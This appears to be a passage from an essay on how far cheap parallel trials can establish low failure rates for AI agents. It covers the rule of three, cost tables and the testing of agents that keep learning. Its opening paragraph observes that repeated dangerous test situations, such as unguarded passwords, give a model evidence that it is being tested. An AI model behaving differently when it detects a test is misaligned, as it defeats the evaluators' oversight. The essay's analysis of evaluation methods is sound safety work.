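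The problem is probably worst for the most informative tests. Importance sampling fills a test with dangerous situations, and repeatedly finding unguarded passwords gives a model more evidence that it is being tested. Testers can make trials more realistic by replaying real tasks with copies of the tools, so that the agent's actions have no real effects. They can also compare failure rates in tests with those in monitored use. As with a driving simulator, this comparison works for common failures but has little statistical power for rare ones.

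### What cheap trials can support

There is an obvious reply to many of these difficulties, which is that testers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, whereas cars have to be driven. The table assumes that a task costs $1, takes ten minutes and has a result that a program can check, and that testers run 1,000 copies in parallel:

| Claimed limit on p | Clean tasks for 95% confidence | Cost | Time |
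|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | $3,000 | 30 minutes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | $30,000 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | $3 million | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | $300 million | 5.7 years |

Evaluation costs vary widely. Cline, which makes a coding agent, reports that one run of a benchmark cost about $50 with the model Kimi K3 and $552 with Claude Fable 5. In a project where an agent improved itself for 17 hours, repeated evaluation used 600 million of the project's one billion tokens. Repeated evaluations support a reliability claim only if they use fresh tasks.

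The reply is right when the version is frozen, a program can detect the failure, and a computer can reproduce the surroundings. A developer could then test a failure-rate limit of one in 10,000 before every weekly release, which no carmaker could do for fatal crashes. The test takes only hours, so the world has little time to change during it.

Parallel copies don't help with claims about next month's users or attackers, because nobody can sample them yet. Personal memories are a partial exception, because testers can pair each random task with a frozen copy of a random user's memory. Memory then becomes part of the operational profile, and the rule of three puts an upper bound on the average p across users. But 10,000 clean trials would still be compatible with one user in 5,000 having an agent that fails every time. Testers would also need permission to use private memories, and the result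 would become outdated as those memories grew.

Cheap trials can support a claim even about an agent that never stops learning, if testers treat a long sequence of tasks as one trial. They start a fresh copy of the agent, let it learn through 1,000 simulated tasks, and count the sequence as one failure if anything dangerous happens. Every copy starts from the same version, so the sequences can be independent and have the same chance of failure, even though p changes within each one. If 300 sequences run without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such sequences contain one. At the assumed prices, this costs $300,000 and takes about a week. The claim covers only the first 1,000 tasks, and it holds only if the agent learns the same things from simulated users and websites as it would from real ones.
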